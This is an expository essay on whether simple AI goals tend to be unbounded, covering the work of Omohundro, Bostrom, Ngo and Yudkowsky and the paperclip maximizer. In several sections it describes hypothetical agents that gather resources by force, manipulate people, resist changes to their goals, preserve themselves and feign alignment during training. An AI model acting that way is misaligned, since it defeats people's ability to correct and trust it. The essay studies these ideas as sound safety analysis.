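# Whether simple goals tend to be unbounded and resource-hungry

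## Goals, short descriptions and the senses of "unbounded"

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, and the decision theorists whose work they draw on, disagree about what a very capable agent with a simple goal would do. The usual example is an agent with the goal "make paperclips". The goal is two words long and sets no target number of paperclips, no end date and no limit on resources. An agent that took it literally and had the means would always have a reason to make another paperclip, and therefore to acquire more steel and machines and to keep anyone from switching the machines off.

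Writers disagree about how typical this case is. Some hold that most goals with short descriptions are like it. Others answer that "press the button once" is about as short and gives no such reasons, and that the length of a goal's description depends on the language used.

### What a goal can be about

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make the average of that number, weighted by probability, as high as possible. The textbook chapter *Sequential Decisions* defines the expected utility of a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, as the sum of u(ω) × P(ω) over every complete history ω that could occur under that policy. Suppose one policy yields 1,000 paperclips for certain, and another yields 3,000 with probability one half and otherwise none. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips scores the two at 1,000 and 1,500, so it chooses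 the gamble.

The classical reason to describe an agent with numbers and averages is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which Levine (2026) presents in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians. The theorem applies to an agent that can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, and does not abruptly reverse a preference when probabilities shift slightly. Blending two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must also never change which of the two it prefers. Such an agent behaves as if it maximized the expectation of some function u. The function au + b, with a > 0, describes the same agent, so the size of the numbers has no meaning. For example, utility n and utility n/1,000,000 lead to identical choices.

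A reward function assigns a number to each state or step, and the agent adds these up over time, usually giving later steps less weight. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) contrasts two settings for studying goals. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions and transitions, an agent collects reward along an endless path. In a finite decision tree, a utility function assigns values to the final outcomes. Reward and utility are closely related, since a sum of rewards is itself a utility function on whole histories.

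Goals also differ in what they are about. In Levine's set-up, a complete history contains the states of the world (which the agent may not see), the agent's observations and its actions, and a utility function may depend on any of these. "There are many paperclips" is a world-state goal. "The camera shows many paperclips" is an observation-based goal. "Send the command to bend wire at every step" is an action-history goal, since it concerns which actions the agent takes, whatever their effects.

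A goal about the state of the world and a goal about sensor readings can lead to the same behavior for a long time before they lead to different behavior. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares a chess agent that strives for a winning position on the board with one that tries to make its sensors report the maximum reward. Both might play the same good moves until the second found a way to tamper with its sensors, which is called wireheading. World-state goals have a different problem. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines utility over a model of the environment that the agent has to learn, and notes that the specification in the goal may match nothing in the learned model. The word "paperclip" is short, but the agent still needs some way to determine which things in the world are paperclips.

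### Every policy maximizes something

If a utility function may depend on anything in the history, the claim that an agent maximizes one rules out no behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) take any policy π, however pointless, and define a reward R_π that is 1 when the agent takes the action π prescribes in its current state and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π collects 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so π is optimal for R_π however far ahead the agent looks.

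AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about histories, crediting the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Whatever an agent did, it could have a utility function that rates exactly that history highest. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches.

One remedy is to narrow the utility function's domain, for example to final holdings. An agent might pay a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another cent to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get an apple back. If the agent values money, no utility function over final holdings fits this behavior, because the agent would have to prefer an apple to the same apple and three cents. A utility function over histories can fit it by assigning value to trading in circles. But restricting goals to final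 holdings is a substantive assumption about the agent, and it does not follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

The other remedy keeps the domain wide and favours simple utility functions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, uses the example of a robot that twitches. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot perfectly. Another program could model the whole world and pick the behaviour that maximizes a utility function, which assigns 1 to the actual consequences of the twitching and 0 to any others. That program predicts the robot equally well but is longer. The post proposes calling a system goal-directed when the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as a maximizer. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible, unlike this one, would have a reason to guard its power supply.

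The proposal resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds a formal measure on that view. One commenter on the twitching-robot post objected that this way of ascribing goals is too broad, since for many people the best available model of a laptop is that it wants something. The objection applies to "the best model for you", but it has less force against "the shortest program", which does not depend on what the laptop's owner knows.

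### Description length and the simplicity prior

The description length of an object, written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a stated language, that produces it. A string of 1,000 digits that repeats "01" five hundred times has a short description because a program with one loop can print it, while a string of 1,000 coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. For a utility function, the program takes a history as input and returns a number. If the language already had a way to count paperclips, "return the count" would be a complete program, and "return the count or 1,000, whichever is smaller" would be slightly longer. No general procedure computes K, so the figures people give for particular goals are upper limits, taken from programs they have managed to write.

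The made-to-order reward R_π has nearly the same description length as the policy π. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that in any reasonable language a short program turns π into R_π. A short program also turns R_π back into π, by choosing the rewarded action in each state. In an environment with 1,000 states and two actions there are 2^1000 policies, and fewer than one in 1,024 of them has a description shorter than 990 bits, because there are too few short programs. A typical policy's made-to-order reward thus takes about 1,000 bits to describe, while "be in state 7 as often as possible" might take a few dozen.

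A simplicity prior turns the preference for short descriptions into probabilities. It gives each goal a weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so each extra bit halves the weight and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Many longer goals can together weigh as much as one short goal. For example, 1,024 goals of 30 bits each have the same total weight as one goal of 20 bits. Any claim about what simple goals are "usually" like is therefore a claim about the total weights of classes of goals.

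Description length depends on the language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, an object's description lengths differ by at most a constant c, which is the same for every object. An interpreter for one language can be written in the other, and putting it in front of any program in the first language gives a program in the second, so c is roughly the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

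Mindermann and Armstrong note that the theorem's constant c can be arbitrarily large, and that one can always devise a perverse language in which a chosen complicated object has the code "0". They write that it is a long-standing open problem which languages count as reasonable. If c is 500 bits, a goal that takes 30 bits in one language may be longer in the other than a goal that took 100 bits in the first, and the two priors may disagree about the relative weight of goals by factors of 2^500 or more. A 500-bit difference hardly matters for an object of a million bits, but goals like "make paperclips" are interesting because they are short, and the theorem is least informative about short descriptions. It therefore offers little reassurance about such goals, although the post on the twitching robot finds it reassuring that people with different languages will disagree by at most a constant.

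Simplicity is also not enough to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns a reward into a policy. For any observed policy, some of the simplest splits that fit are absurd. One pairs a reward of zero with a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward, and another pairs a reward that penalises the actions the policy takes with a planner that picks the worst action. Even a sensible split has a counterpart with the opposite reward that takes about as long to describe. A preference for short goals therefore predicts behaviour only when combined with an assumption about the agent's competence, usually that it pursues its goal well. Shah, in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, questions whether an intelligent agent must have a goal at all. No theorem of this kind shows that it must, although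 he thinks economic efficiency makes it quite likely that a superintelligent system would have one by default.

### Three things that "unbounded" can mean

Writers use "unbounded" for a utility function with no upper bound, for a goal that nothing fully satisfies, and for behaviour that takes ever more resources. Three ways of valuing n paperclips show that these are separate properties.

| Utility of n paperclips | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Ceiling | Is one more always better? |
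|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | none | yes |
| min(n, 1000) | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000, reached | no, not after the thousandth |
| 1 − e^(−n/1000) | 0.095 | 0.632 | 0.99995 | 1, never reached | yes |

A utility function is bounded if its values never exceed some ceiling, whether or not the agent can reach it. This is a weak property. If the reachable universe has room for at most N paperclips, then a utility function that counts paperclips is bounded by N, and this doesn't change the agent's choices. Levine states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for a finite set of outcomes, and every utility function on a finite set has a highest value. A ceiling on each step's reward doesn't put a ceiling on the total. Mindermann and Armstrong keep all rewards between −1 and 1, but an agent that receives 1 at every step forever, without discounting, has a total that grows without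 limit.

A more important distinction is between satiable goals, which reach their highest value at some finite amount of resources, and open-ended goals, for which more resources always allow a higher value. If n is the number of paperclips, the function min(n, 1000) is satiable. The function 1 − e^(−n/1000) is open-ended even though it never exceeds 1. At 10,000 paperclips, one more adds about 0.00000005, and an agent with no other concern will still prefer to have it. When outcomes are certain, this agent ranks every pair of options the same way as an agent with utility n. When outcomes are uncertain, it is more cautious. Offered 1,000 paperclips for certain or an even chance of 3,000, it compares 0.632 with 0.475 and chooses the certain 1,000, while the agent with utility n takes the gamble.

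This changes if each paperclip made also subtracts a millionth of a unit of utility. The agent with the curved function then does best to stop at about 6,908 paperclips, whereas the agent with utility n never stops. However, adding the penalty makes the description of the goal longer.

"Unbounded" can also describe an agent's behaviour. An agent is resource-hungry when its best policy is to acquire far more than its task seems to need, and that depends on more than the shape of its utility function. An agent that values only the paperclips it makes in the next ten seconds has an open-ended goal but no time to gather more resources. Conversely, an agent with the satiable goal min(n, 1000) may still have a use for more resources if it cannot be sure it has counted correctly.

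### Where the positions divide

Some people expect simple goals to be open-ended because a limit is an extra clause and every clause adds bits to a goal's description, so a simplicity prior puts most of its weight on goals without limits. Opponents reply that many goals with short descriptions are short-sighted, quickly satisfied or concerned only with the agent's own inputs, and that a limit may add very few bits. Others think the dispute over limits matters less than it seems, because even an agent with a modest target can gain from extra resources that make success more certain. Still others hold that there is no fact about which goals are simple without an agreed language for describing them.

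The argument that agents with many different goals will seek resources usually rests on instrumental convergence. This is the claim that some means, such as resources and survival, are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", a formulation that *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove a version of this claim, starting from the case where no goal is favoured over another. Whether their theorems still hold when goals with short descriptions get more weight is a separate question. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the leading informal defences nor the theorems establish the claim in the strong form that arguments for existential risk from power-seeking AI require.

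Finally, researchers disagree about whether the simplicity of goals matters for the systems that people actually train. *Simplicity arguments for scheming* considers evidence that the standard training procedure for neural networks favours simpler functions, other things equal. Levine warns that a system trained on a reward function often does not adopt that function as its own goal, and thinks no one has yet found a theory that could predict which goal it does adopt.

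## The case that simple goals are open-ended

The argument that simple goals tend to be open-ended begins with the length of a goal's description and ends with the behaviour of the agent that pursues it. Several people supplied its parts. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom argued between 2007 and 2012 that agents with quite ordinary goals would have reasons to gather resources. In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave reasons to think that the simplest goals also lack narrow limits. Put together, the argument has five steps:

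1. A limit takes extra description. "Count the paperclips" is a complete rule, while "count the paperclips in this room until Friday" also needs a definition of the room and of Friday.
2. The shortest way to value a whole world is to value its parts and add up the results. One small test, "is there a paperclip here?", then works for every part, and no further instructions are needed for how the parts combine.
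3. A rule about the world applies everywhere in the world. Nothing in the test mentions the Earth, this century or the agent, so a paperclip in another galaxy a million years from now counts as much as one on the desk.
4. More matter and more time therefore allow a higher total, which makes the goal open-ended.
5. Matter, energy and the agent's own continued operation all help to raise the total, so an agent that pursues the goal competently will try to acquire and keep them.

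Let f(x, t) be 1 if there is a paperclip in small region x at time t, and 0 otherwise. The unlimited goal is the sum of f(x, t) over all regions and times. To confine it to one room and one week, a programmer has to add a description of both. If that takes 40 bits, a simplicity prior gives the confined goal about a trillionth of the weight of the unlimited one.

The sum also determines how the agent treats risk. Suppose it has 1,000 tonnes of steel and could spend 10 of them on an expedition with a one in twenty chance of bringing back 1,000 more. The expected net gain is 40 tonnes, so the agent sends the expedition. An agent with the utility function min(n, 1000) that is sure it already has 1,000 paperclips would gain nothing even if the expedition succeeded.

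Rohin Shah argued that maximizing some utility function does not make an agent goal-directed. But he also wrote that if a system explicitly represents its utility function, that function must be fairly simple, and that simple utility functions seem particularly likely to lead to goal-directed behaviour. The made-to-order reward R_π helps explain why an explicit function must be simple, since a system that stored R_π for a complicated policy would in effect be storing the policy twice. A utility function short enough to write down has to be a rule that covers many situations at once.

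Shah's remark concerns only systems with an explicit utility function, and goal-directed behaviour need not be open-ended. For example, an agent whose explicit utility is 1 if someone has pressed a button and 0 otherwise is goal-directed until someone presses the button.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from modification, avoid damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

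The version in the conference proceedings, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot, which he says will be dangerous unless its designers are very careful. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's site, describes the robot's reasoning in more detail. The robot needs computers to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting both. If it had copies in different places, losing one would be less serious. Since more efficient code means better chess, it would also study computer science and compiler design. According to the paper, the robot would have no qualms about manipulating people or taking their resources by force.

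The robot's goal is simple in the everyday sense that it takes only a few words to state. Omohundro's claim covers systems of any design, so he does not say that simple goals are more dangerous than complicated ones, and he does not compare goals by the length of their descriptions. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he contrasts simple goals such as playing chess with realistic situations, in which goals conflict. A robot that should play both chess and checkers has to decide how much each is worth, and he introduces utility functions to record such weights.

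The chess example also leaves unclear what the designer meant by "play chess", which matters for step 4. If the goal is to win one game, a robot can finish in an afternoon, and hiring a tutor would not be worth the time. The subgoals that Omohundro describes make sense if the goal is to play as well as possible, in as many games as possible, for as long as possible.

Later readers connected his definition of a drive with the idea that goals with limits are rare. If the drives are present unless someone counteracts them, a goal without them must contain something extra. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, from a forum where much of this discussion took place, treats goals that would limit an AI's growth as rare and relatively specific. It is not obvious that they are, since "use as few resources as possible" is just as short as "use as many resources as possible".

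LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence* considers four very different superintelligent agents and relies less on the claim that limits are rare. One agent maximizes paperclips, one maximizes diamonds, one wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible, and one wants a flourishing intergalactic civilization. All four would want to transport matter and energy efficiently. The button goal concerns one small object, and an agent can satisfy it at any moment with a finger. It is open-ended only in time, but the agent still wants matter and energy because it has to keep the button pressed for a very long time against anything that might interfere.

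### Bostrom on easy goals and cheap resources

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives three examples of what an artificial mind might have as its only final goal: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating decimals of pi indefinitely, and maximizing the number of paperclips in its future light cone (the region of space and time it could ever affect). He writes that it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals like these than one with a human-like set of values.

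Bostrom's claim is about engineering. A short description could plausibly make a goal easy to build into an AI, but he does not measure goals in bits or say that simple goals lack limits. One of his examples, counting the grains of sand on Boracay, is finite. The other two, calculating decimal places of pi and making paperclips, are open-ended because he included the words "indefinitely" and "maximize" in them.

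He nevertheless expects that in many situations an agent with any of the three goals would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. He argues that an agent with mature technology could use matter, energy and time for almost any purpose, and that getting more would take very few resources because a single self-reproducing spacecraft could begin settling much of the observable universe. Very small benefits would then be enough to justify expansion.

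Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could use resources from elsewhere. It could build computers to work out better uses for the planet, and build stronger defences around it. His most extreme example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there were 32 and that they all met the specification. Each check would add less expected utility than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no relevant downside and no other action had a higher expected utility.

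If Bostrom is right about such agents, the argument depends much less on simplicity, because even goals with a written limit can lead to step 5. But his conditions are strict. The agent must be able to expand easily and turn raw matter into usable resources, and it must not face similarly powerful rivals that have already taken what there is. He says that strategic considerations among several powerful agents complicate the reasoning in ways we do not yet fully understand. His argument for self-preservation also assumes that the goal extends some way into the future.

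He also considers whether discounting, which gives later results less weight, would eventually stop the expansion. Suppose the agent multiplies the value of anything that happens t years from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly less than 1. Launching a probe in year t uses resources worth C, and d years later the probe finds resources worth V. The launch is worthwhile if γ^(t+d) V > γ^t C. The factor γ^t cancels, leaving γ^d V > C, so the passage of time alone never makes the launches stop being worthwhile. But by the same inequality, a sufficiently impatient agent would never launch the first probe. If γ is one half, resources that arrive after ten years are worth only 1/1,024 of their value on arrival.

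Bostrom also writes in the paper that an agent may have a reason to simplify its own utility function. It might delete a part that takes a lot of resources to store or process compared with the chance that the part will ever make a difference. This is a weak reason to expect agents to remove a distant limit, such as "stop at 10^30 paperclips", because the clause takes only a few dozen bits, a negligible amount of storage for an advanced machine.

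### Ngo's reconstruction

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom gives a reason for the claim in steps 2 and 3 that the simplest goals are sums over the whole world. Ngo's first post of 2024 offers one. He presents it as his own version of an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, without claiming that he endorses it or that Yudkowsky would. Its conclusion is that very intelligent AI systems may come to want to fill the universe with some tiny pattern that means nothing to people, which he calls "squiggles". The argument rests on three premises.

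The first is that greater intelligence requires more compressed representations. Ngo describes intelligence as the ability to discover patterns in the world and take advantage of them. Someone who recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels only has to remember the pattern and any details that don't fit it, rather than every pixel. Compression algorithms work in broadly the same way. Ngo calls the computer scientist Marcus Hutter the most prominent advocate of this idea, and regards the success of models trained to predict text and other data as vindicating it. He doesn't commit to a mechanism, and says compression might come from the main training run, later fine-tuning or techniques not yet invented.

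For the second premise, Ngo argues that the simplest goals will be linearly decomposable, meaning that an agent can evaluate many parts separately and add up the results. Such goals are simpler because the rule for evaluating them can deal with small parts and ignore interactions between them. He lists four kinds of decomposability: over space, time, possible worlds and features.

| Parts to be added | A goal that decomposes this way | A goal that does not |
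|---|---|---|
| Regions of space | Have many trees: count them on each island and add | Have the same number of trees on both islands |
| Moments in time | Keep the lamp lit: score each hour and add | Never leave the lamp off for two hours running |
| Possible worlds | Save as many lives as possible on average: multiply each outcome by its probability and add | Make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be |
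| Features of an outcome | Rate a holiday by adding points for weather, food and price | Rate a holiday as worthless if any one of these is bad |

Decomposability over possible worlds is the expected-utility rule. Risk aversion does not violate it, as a commenter pointed out after Ngo suggested that it might. An agent with the utility function 1 − e^(−n/1000), where n is the number of paperclips, is cautious but still averages utility over possible worlds. However, this function is not decomposable over space. If two rooms contain 1,000 paperclips each, valuing the rooms separately gives 0.632 twice, or 1.264 in total, while the function gives 0.865 for all 2,000 paperclips together, so the agent can't value one room without knowing what is in the other.

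Decomposability over space also explains why the patterns should be tiny. If every object that passes the test earns one point, the agent gets the highest total by making each object as small as the test allows.

Ngo adds that the simplest goals will be broadly scoped. He considers the goal of increasing the number of squiggles in "this room", which would soon leave an agent with little use for extra resources. But "room" depends on human customs, and a complete definition would have to settle many borderline cases, such as whether an alcove or an open doorway belongs to the room. "On this planet" is cleaner, and "in our light cone" is cleaner still because physics defines it exactly. This claim is more careful than step 1 because it allows that the simplest goals have a boundary, although the boundary that takes the fewest words to state precisely is enormous.

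An earlier version of the post went further and treated "as many squiggles as possible", with no boundary, as the simplest goal. Ngo changed it after the researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate constraints on rational preferences. Suppose a well-known lottery gives an agent 2 paperclips with probability one half, 4 with probability one quarter, 8 with probability one eighth, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number, so the total is infinite, and it remains infinite if the agent has only a one in a billion chance of playing. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips would give up any fixed number of them for that chance, or for any smaller one, but not for a chance of zero. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rules out this kind of abrupt reversal. Ngo took the problem as a sign that goals with no boundary have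 some hidden complexity. He also mentions Alex Zhu's warning that even "in our light cone" becomes complicated if there are many universes.

The third premise is that goals will move towards this simple form as AI systems become more intelligent. Training is the obvious obstacle, since a system that made squiggles would lose reward. Ngo answers that a system that understands it is in training may behave well to gain people's trust, whatever its final goal. This is known as deceptive alignment, and it would make the system's behaviour weak evidence of its goal. If training also favours simple internal representations, it could push the goal steadily towards squiggles without changing the system's behaviour.

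Ngo compares this to a person adopting utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total welfare. Utilitarians start with ordinary values such as honesty and kindness and come to treat them as approximations to a single, broader one. Some define welfare as a list of good things, others as satisfied preferences, and others as pleasure alone. Each of these definitions gives up more of the original values for a simpler theory. The most extreme utilitarians would fill the universe with whatever small arrangement of matter best produces pleasure. Ngo says that the squiggle hypothesis amounts to expecting AI systems to have similar motives for similar reasons. He adds that only some of an AI's goals need to have this form, since an agent that also cares about other things can still use another galaxy.

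He describes arguments about which goals are simple as very vague and speculative, and claims only that the conclusion is plausible. That caution seems right for the second premise in particular, because he shows that a sum over light-cone squiggles is simpler than a goal about rooms or justice, but does not compare it with other very short goals, such as those about a single event or the agent's own inputs.

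### From compression to systematicity

Ngo's second post, also from 2024, revises the first premise. Heavy compression makes knowledge slow to use. In theory one could derive all of chemistry from particle physics, but nobody could cook a meal that way, so people and AI models store huge numbers of facts that they could have derived. An intelligent mind has many uncompressed representations alongside its compressed ones, and adding compressed ones may increase the total amount it stores.

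Ngo therefore replaces compression with "systematicity", the extent to which an agent's representations form a hierarchy, with simple ones at the top from which the agent could derive the rest. His example is a park ranger who learns about evolution. The ranger still knows the same facts about the park's animals, but now has a structure to put them in and will make better predictions about an unfamiliar species. Ngo admits that he cannot rigorously justify the claim that intelligence pushes minds toward systematicity.

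The change weakens the link between intelligence and short goals. A mind under pressure to become systematic may keep many particular values, as the ranger keeps the facts about animals, if they fit under a few general principles. If those principles later conflict with a particular value, the argument works only if the agent sides with the principles, which Ngo thinks it often would. He argues that an agent with many conflicting goals and no way to settle the conflicts will struggle to act coherently, and that an agent that pursues its goals hard will keep running into cases its old categories don't cover. Deciding each case arbitrarily makes its goals more and more complicated, while looking for a principle makes them more systematic.

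In a reply to a critic, he gives an example of how such a change might happen. Someone who believes the Earth is flat might have the goal of reaching its edge. After learning that the Earth is round, they could keep this goal only by constructing an elaborate imaginary world that has an edge, and would more naturally adopt a simpler goal, such as going into space or reaching the poles. The critic replied that better concepts usually let an agent describe the same goal more briefly, without changing the goal.

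Ngo finds one objection to the third premise persuasive. By default, AI systems will not want their goals to change much, because a changed goal would get in the way of the present one. They may therefore give up some things, including some intelligence, to keep the goals they have. He says this objection, unlike the hope that people will succeed in controlling the process, does not weaken as systems become more capable. He calls it only an intuition and says it counts mainly against squiggles and much less against other kinds of misaligned goals.

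The objection comes from the same body of argument as step 5. Omohundro and Bostrom both say that almost any capable agent has reason to protect its own goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose, and also finds a bias towards preserving desires. The stronger this tendency, the less reason we have to expect a capable agent to choose to simplify a complicated goal into a short one. The objection does not apply to changes that training makes before the agent can influence its own training, and a goal that was short from the start does not need to drift.

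### Where the objections apply

Critics of step 1 grant that a limit adds bits, but say that a round number such as 1,000 may add very few. They also argue that there are many possible limits, so a fair comparison has to add up the weights of all the limited versions of a goal and compare the total with the weight of the single unlimited version.

One objection to step 2 is that there are other short ways to combine the results of a test besides adding them. The goal "there is a paperclip somewhere" uses the same test as "count the paperclips", but one paperclip fully satisfies it. People who doubt that any language for describing goals is neutral object to steps 1 and 2, because both depend on which rules count as short.

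Myopic goals and observation-based goals are the main counterexamples to step 3. For example, a goal about the agent's own reward signal is short to describe but concerns only one small part of the world. A separate dispute about step 3 is whether "forever" takes fewer bits to specify than "now".

Step 4 assumes that the agent wants more of what it counts. The goal "have as few paperclips as possible" also sums over every region and moment, but in a world with no paperclips its value is already as high as possible, and extra matter cannot raise it.

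Bostrom's example of a 32-paperclip agent suggests that an agent may seek resources even if the steps before step 5 fail, but sceptics of step 5 question how many resources a nearly satisfied agent would use for one more check. Researchers have also tried to derive step 5 mathematically from the structure of an agent's options. TurnTrout, an AI researcher, proved in a 2021 post that in some environments simplicity priors give non-negligible probability to reward functions that make power-seeking optimal. He called the proof's lower bound rather weak. As of 2024 he no longer endorses the post. He still considers its technical explanations correct but thinks its speculation was wrong.

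## The paperclip maximizer: where it came from and how it is misread

The paperclip maximizer first appeared in print in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), before the arguments of Omohundro and Ngo. The example was about motives rather than simplicity. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its only aim could be to serve humanity, with no wish to free itself. It could also have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist any attempt to change it.

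Later in the paper Bostrom imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing an AI's goal system. The AI turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. No one in either passage asks the AI to make paperclips, and together the passages take up a few sentences of a six-page paper.

The better-known version comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of maximizing paperclip production, and it converts the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. The book also considers AIs with limited targets, such as making exactly one million paperclips.

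### Who thought of it first

Yudkowsky believes the paperclip example was his, but says it could still be Bostrom's. He discussed its origin in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast interview published by MIRI, the institute where he works. He said someone had searched the mailing list where the idea plausibly began, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips".

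The earliest known message dates from 11 March 2003, when Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, describing hostile AIs as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom's conference took place more than four months later, from 28 July to 2 August, and his paper appeared on his website within days. But authors finish conference papers well before the conference, so Bostrom may have written his passage before or after the message. His reference list includes two texts by Yudkowsky, and he credits nobody for the paperclips.

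Yudkowsky remembers an earlier and fuller message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. One later search of the archives of Extropians and SL4, a mailing list he founded, found nothing before March 2003. The remaining possibility is private conversations, which no archive would hold.

Successive versions of Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry shared with LessWrong, credit the example first to Bostrom, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky "circa 2003", and finally to Yudkowsky alone. The dates suggest that Yudkowsky was the first to use the word in public, but they don't settle who had the idea.

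### An order or an accident

That entry was renamed between September 2020 and April 2023, reflecting a dispute about what the example means. People who work on AI safety distinguish outer alignment failures, in which people specify the wrong goal and the AI adopts it, from inner alignment failures, in which people aim at one goal and the AI ends up with another. The example can be read as an outer failure, where someone asked for paperclips and got far too many, or as an inner failure, where the AI ended up with a goal nobody asked for.

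Many retellings take the outer reading. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter about Bostrom in a 2025 book, has the AI "tasked with improving the output of a paperclip factory" and then quotes Bostrom's 2003 paper, which contains no such task. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun presents the example as one of poorly specified AI and asks readers to imagine giving a capable system the paperclip objective.

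Yudkowsky rejects the factory story for two reasons. He told Harris that the first artificial general intelligence will come from a laboratory dedicated to building one, just as the first airplane didn't assemble itself in a junk heap, and that its builders will not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He said he had originally been answering someone who thought that whatever minds smarter than ours create will be worthwhile, so we should not stand in their way. He worried that an AI would end up with a "randomly rolled" utility function whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. He later called such a shape a "squiggle" to keep readers from thinking of office supplies.

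His surviving early messages neither confirm nor refute this account. The one from March 2003 does not mention molecules or explain how the AI got its goal. Eleven months later, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a message to SL4, Yudkowsky (2004) advised anyone who wants something besides paperclips not to build a paperclip optimizer. This advice treats the goal as the builder's choice, which fits the outer reading, but it may have been only a quip.

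The outer reading still contains a sound warning that an AI which does exactly what people specify will also pursue whatever they specified badly. Yudkowsky objects to treating the story as a forecast. Readers who take it as one can reasonably answer that nobody would tell a powerful machine to maximize paperclips, and may then dismiss the whole subject.

The goal is also simple for different reasons under the two readings. If a person gives the goal as an order, it is short because short orders are easy to give. If the goal arises by accident, chance alone doesn't explain why it is short, because a utility function chosen at random would almost certainly have an enormous description, as a random policy does. The accidental reading therefore needs a process that favours short goals, such as Ngo's pressure towards compression, or some other reason for the agent to fill space with one shape.

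### What the example shows

Yudkowsky's separate LessWrong entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the agent's utility as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One paperclip lasting a million years counts as much as a thousand lasting a thousand years each. The entry adds that the agent may be a "bounded maximizer", meaning that its ability to evaluate options is limited. Its utility function still has no ceiling, and between any two options it has evaluated, it takes the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

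Other versions of the thought experiment score the agent differently. Bostrom's 2003 agent has the goal of manufacturing paperclips, so it could raise its score by melting down finished ones and remaking them. The agent in LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* aims to have as many as possible in its collection, and an earlier version of that entry suggested that it might earn money to buy them. Both goals take about equally few words to describe, and in each case more matter and energy allow a higher score.

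So a goal can be short, open-ended and worthless to people. Arun suspects, though, that a world committed to making paperclips would be surprisingly rich. Any riches in science or industry would last only as long as they helped to produce paperclips. Yudkowsky's claim is about the end product, which he thinks would be pointless to even the most broad-minded observer.

Because its goal is open-ended, the agent always gains from more matter, so it has a reason to use human bodies as well as larger sources, unless collecting the bodies would use more resources than it yields. A commenter on the economics site Econlib (2016) argued that an AI in search of atoms would do better to harvest dark matter than human bodies. That would be reassuring if the agent needed only a fixed quantity of matter.

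### Why a clever agent would keep a silly goal

Yudkowsky told Harris that people who respect intelligence tend to doubt that something so clever would spend its time on paperclips, while people who think of machines as lifeless doubt that one could be so powerful.

Keith Henson made a version of this objection on the SL4 list in 2004. He wrote that an AI that thought about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, then to report covers, and finally give up on fastening paper and make magnetic storage instead. Yudkowsky answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson had described an agent that wants to keep documents together and uses paperclips as a means. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could know what people use them for and still have no reason to change its plans.

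In the interview with Harris, Yudkowsky supports this with a thought experiment. A visitor from another dimension offers our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we manufacture. We would work out how to make a great many, and we would still harvest food, do research and defend ourselves, because all of these would help us make more. An agent that valued paperclips in themselves could make the same plans. It would only need to keep working out which course of action leads to the most paperclips, which is a question of fact, and then follow it. This is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that great intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

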